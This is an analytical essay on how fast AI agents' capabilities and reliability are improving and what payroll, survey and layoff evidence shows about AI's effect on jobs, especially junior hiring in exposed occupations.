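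On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the theory that models improve fastest at tasks that a program can score.

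The pace of improvement is also uncertain. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that from the public version. The LessWrong post on METR's horizons instead predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

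### Sudden repairs and slow improvements

Mollick points out that fixing one weakness can open up a whole category of work, which is a reason to expect some failures to end abruptly. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time but the tenth only 5% of the time. It completes the task in fewer than 5% of attempts. If developers raise its success rate on the tenth step to 99%, it completes the task in about 90% of attempts. Every other task held back by that step improves too. A long period of failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure will continue.

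Mertens and colleagues at MIT found steady gains and few jumps, which seems to contradict Mollick's view that AI improves in jumps. But their tasks left out sending emails, opening files and operating software, the kinds of steps Mollick has in mind. Both could be right if AI's writing and analysis improve gradually while its use of tools improves in jumps.

The usual reply is Karpathy's "march of nines", the idea that a fix may make an agent usable but reliability comes slowly. Ord estimated that each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, would take about two years if horizons doubled every seven months and failure rates were constant. It would take about 13 months if horizons doubled every four months, the figure Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Even at that faster pace, it would take nearly two years on a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's.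 In MIT's data, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so each nine would take seven to nine years.

The next table applies these rates to an agent that fails 10% of its attempts at some kind of task in December 2026. The MIT row uses a halving time of 2.5 years.

| Assumption | Failures in August 2027 | Failures in May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, horizon doubles every four months | 2.6% | Under 0.01% |
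| Curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, horizon doubles every four months | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Failure rate falls as in MIT's data | 8.3% | 3.9% |

All three rows imply that in August 2027, the last date for Suleyman's forecast, employers would still need to check work in which mistakes are costly. By May 2030, the last date for Amodei's, the rows point to very different labour markets. Agents are more reliable than almost any employee in the first row, but still get about one attempt in 25 wrong in the last. MIT's tasks resemble office work more closely than METR's do, which favours the slower rate, but its measurements end in 2025 and would not show any acceleration since then.

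The table describes erratic mistakes, which become rarer as models improve. It is less useful for tasks that an agent fails every time, as GPT-6 Astra did with many of ShellBench's errands. Developers may be able to fix such a failure in the next update, but it can last for years if they don't know about it or don't think it's worth fixing.

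## What has happened to jobs so far

Agents' test scores are a poor guide to what has happened to jobs. Even before agents are reliable, employers may put off hiring because they expect better ones next year, or cut staff and accept worse work. They may also have reliable agents and still need everyone they employ.

AI could affect a firm's staff in four ways. The firm may hire fewer people while keeping those it has. It may reduce its staff by dismissing people or not replacing those who leave. It may keep its staff but change their duties. Or agents may take over whole jobs.

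### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

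Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three it grew by about 10%. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs has a shortfall of

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Almost half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so fewer than 19% of the more exposed jobs have gone. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 2%.

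Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Since 2022, young people have left or lost their jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large in exposed jobs as in others. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. However, the Stanford economists cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

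The declines are concentrated in occupations where people ask Claude to do a task for them, and don't appear where people mostly use it for help with their own work. This is the study's best reason for suspecting that AI caused them, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously affect the first kind of job more than the second. But the usage records come from Anthropic and don't show which employers use AI. ADP's records don't identify the firms, so the economists could not check whether those that stopped hiring used AI agents.

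The researchers checked several other explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
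| All three | −8.0 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining difference could be due to chance. How much this weakens the case that AI caused the gap depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, AI may be getting the blame for that. But language models are particularly good at the knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

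The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in that survey grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13.2 points less in the ADP sample. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where much knowledge work takes place, the gap is similar in both, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. The decline in those industries is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's customers.

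### Remote work as the cause

Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the jobs that language models can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI. Remote work could reduce junior hiring on its own, since beginners need supervision and learn from the people sitting near them. In a study that measures only exposure to AI, the effects of remote work may therefore look like effects of AI.

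To separate the effects of the two kinds of exposure, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated each effect on its own, then both in the same calculation. The table gives the change in the share of hires who are junior, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average.

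| Units compared | Remote work alone | Remote work, allowing for AI | AI alone | AI, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Broad occupations within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Most of AI's apparent effect disappears, while the effect of remote work hardly changes. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later shifted their hiring away from juniors more than similar firms that had not advertised them.

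The design also has limits. It measures the junior share of hires, which can fall either because firms hire fewer junior people or because they hire more senior ones. Both happened in these four countries. The data show which firms actually offered remote work but not which ones actually used AI, and they end in 2025. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They define "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler's data provider infers it from job titles and work histories on online CVs, so the two teams may be counting different people. Brynjolfsson's team also found slower growth among young workers in exposed jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't directly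 explain that slowdown, though online banking might explain it for tellers.

The two causes may also work together. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could take over. If he is right, the firms that went remote were also the best prepared to use AI, and the decline can't be clearly attributed to one cause or the other.

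### When the decline began

Deming nevertheless doubts that AI started the fall in junior hiring. He told OPB that it began about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). A team led by Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University has examined the timing in more detail.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) first uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. The risk of claiming began to rise in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022. It levelled off in the quarters after ChatGPT's release, when an effect of AI should have been growing. The rise closely followed US interest rates, and once the researchers controlled for those, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. According to Fortune, Google economists had also blamed interest rates when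 the first Stanford study appeared.

Unemployment insurance claims are a poor test of the Stanford finding, though. People who have never had a job usually can't claim, so a firm that stops hiring graduates barely affects the figures. The claims data also sort workers into only 22 broad occupational groups.

The team's second source, more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, is better suited to the question. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months, and in some cases a year, before ChatGPT's release. AI can hardly have caused a decline that began so early. Employ America notes that even in September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the first edition of a Census Bureau survey that they used AI.

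But a decline can continue for a different reason than the one that started it. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that by mid-2020, employment of young workers in these jobs had risen 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, and that it has since fallen 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came afterwards, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. Frank's data on job starts end in December 2024, so they miss the most recent part of the fall.

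The Stanford economists have become less definite about when AI's effect began. In a February follow-up report, described in ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), they say it could have begun anytime from 2022 to 2024. A later start is more plausible because few firms used AI at first, but the wider range also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any decline in those years would fit.

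These studies provide little evidence about agents specifically. Karpathy thought coding agents started to work well in December 2025. The records used by Frank and by Lambert and Schindler end before then, and the Stanford data continue for only six months afterward. Any effect of AI in these studies comes mostly from chatbots, or from what employers expected of AI.

### Unemployment among graduates

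Unemployment among young graduates has risen over the past three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Such a rise might be expected if firms are hiring fewer beginners. The rate for recent graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures listed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

An unemployment rate of 5.6% doesn't suggest that the job market for graduates has collapsed, but it is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones. The New York Fed also reports that 42% of recent graduates work in jobs that don't normally need a degree. That share has many causes, but the unemployment rate doesn't show it.

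Unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to college. The Economic Policy Institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not causing the weak job market, because these workers are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI.

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) studied data from the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. In the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree, and many of them do office and administrative work. As exposure rose, exposed jobs employed fewer people under 30 and fewer people without degrees, but more graduates. If AI is responsible, it may be hurting clerks without degrees at least as much as would-be analysts.

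### More AI in firms, and a bottleneck after the code

By the summer of 2026, about 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The survey's questions have changed since 2023, so the 3.7% figure is not directly comparable. The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write adverts counts as much as one whose agents process every invoice.

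In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents up, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit. Companies may need time to reorganise before they profit from agents, but if agents had already replaced many employees, wage bills would have fallen and more companies should have noticed an effect.

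AI can increase coding without a matching increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the bottleneck. Suppose that coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

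1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8).

For this to equal 1.3, s must be about 36%. Even if coding took no time, the same staff could produce only 56% more releases, because people would still have to decide what to build and then review, test and approve the code. Coding's true share may differ, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

The gap also affects how many staff a firm can cut. If output per person rose 30%, the firm could cut 23% of its staff and still produce the same number of releases. A manager who looked only at coding activity might think it could cut 64%, which would leave too few people to do the other work a release requires.

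The study doesn't show whether agents' failures at simple tasks cause this bottleneck. The remaining work includes simple tasks, such as filling in a release form, and harder ones, such as choosing which feature customers want. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is limited, and better agents would not remove that limit.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some companies have cut staff and named AI as the reason. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He told shareholders that AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do more.

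Block clearly cut staff, but Dorsey's explanation that AI was the reason is hard to check. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and hired heavily during the pandemic, so it might have needed to shrink anyway. An executive who has hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame layoffs on AI instead. Block's share price also jumped on the news.

Critics accuse firms of "AI washing", which Frank and colleagues define as blaming AI for job cuts whose real causes are financial, such as poor performance or earlier overhiring. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) likewise says that firms used the story that AI kills jobs to justify layoffs.

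Meta's job cuts in 2026 raise a different possibility, that a company may dismiss people to help pay for AI whether or not the AI can do their work. Meta was spending enormous sums on data centres. AI would be a real cause of such layoffs, but they would not be evidence of what agents can do.

A company would have to publish what its laid-off workers did, who or what does that work now, and how well, to show that agents had replaced them. Layoff announcements rarely include any of this. The company's later hiring is more informative, because a company that can't manage without those workers will have to bring some back.

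The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union said that calls were rising and that team leaders had to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

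Both cases fit the critics' view that agents can do most of a job and still fail at a part that matters. But they are two examples from one kind of work, and both systems are older than the agents of late 2026. Nobody knows how typical they are, because the news covers reversals but not firms that quietly manage with fewer people.

### Which of the four outcomes has happened

The strongest evidence is for a decline in hiring, and only among young people in exposed occupations. It is uncertain how much of that decline AI caused. AI is unlikely to have caused all of it, because the decline started early and overlaps with remote work. But AI is hard to rule out as a partial cause, because the decline has kept widening and is linked with automation. In the spring of 2026, employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, after planning a small cut the previous autumn, according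 to a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey cited in *The Capability Transfer*.

Block and some other companies announced staff cuts, but total employment in occupations exposed to AI has kept growing. Firms that shrink may be losing work to others that expand, or the cuts may still be too small to see among millions of workers.

Duties are changing more widely. In 2026, 35% of entry-level job adverts asked for AI skills, according to the same association. The Stanford economists found somewhat faster employment growth for workers over 40 in occupations where people use Claude mainly as an aid. Frank and colleagues report that researchers found nearly everyone used chatbots in Danish workplaces that supported them, with no measurable effect on earnings.

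The only evidence that agents have fully replaced workers consists of claims about particular teams. No study described here found an occupation that agents had taken over entirely. Payroll data could not show such a takeover directly, because they record who is employed, not who or what does the work.

The hiring gap is also well short of Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. It grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and part of it would again come from growth in other jobs. The gap would have to grow noticeably faster to reach half. We can't tell from these figures whether it will, because they cover only a few months in which agents worked well enough for many firms to try them.
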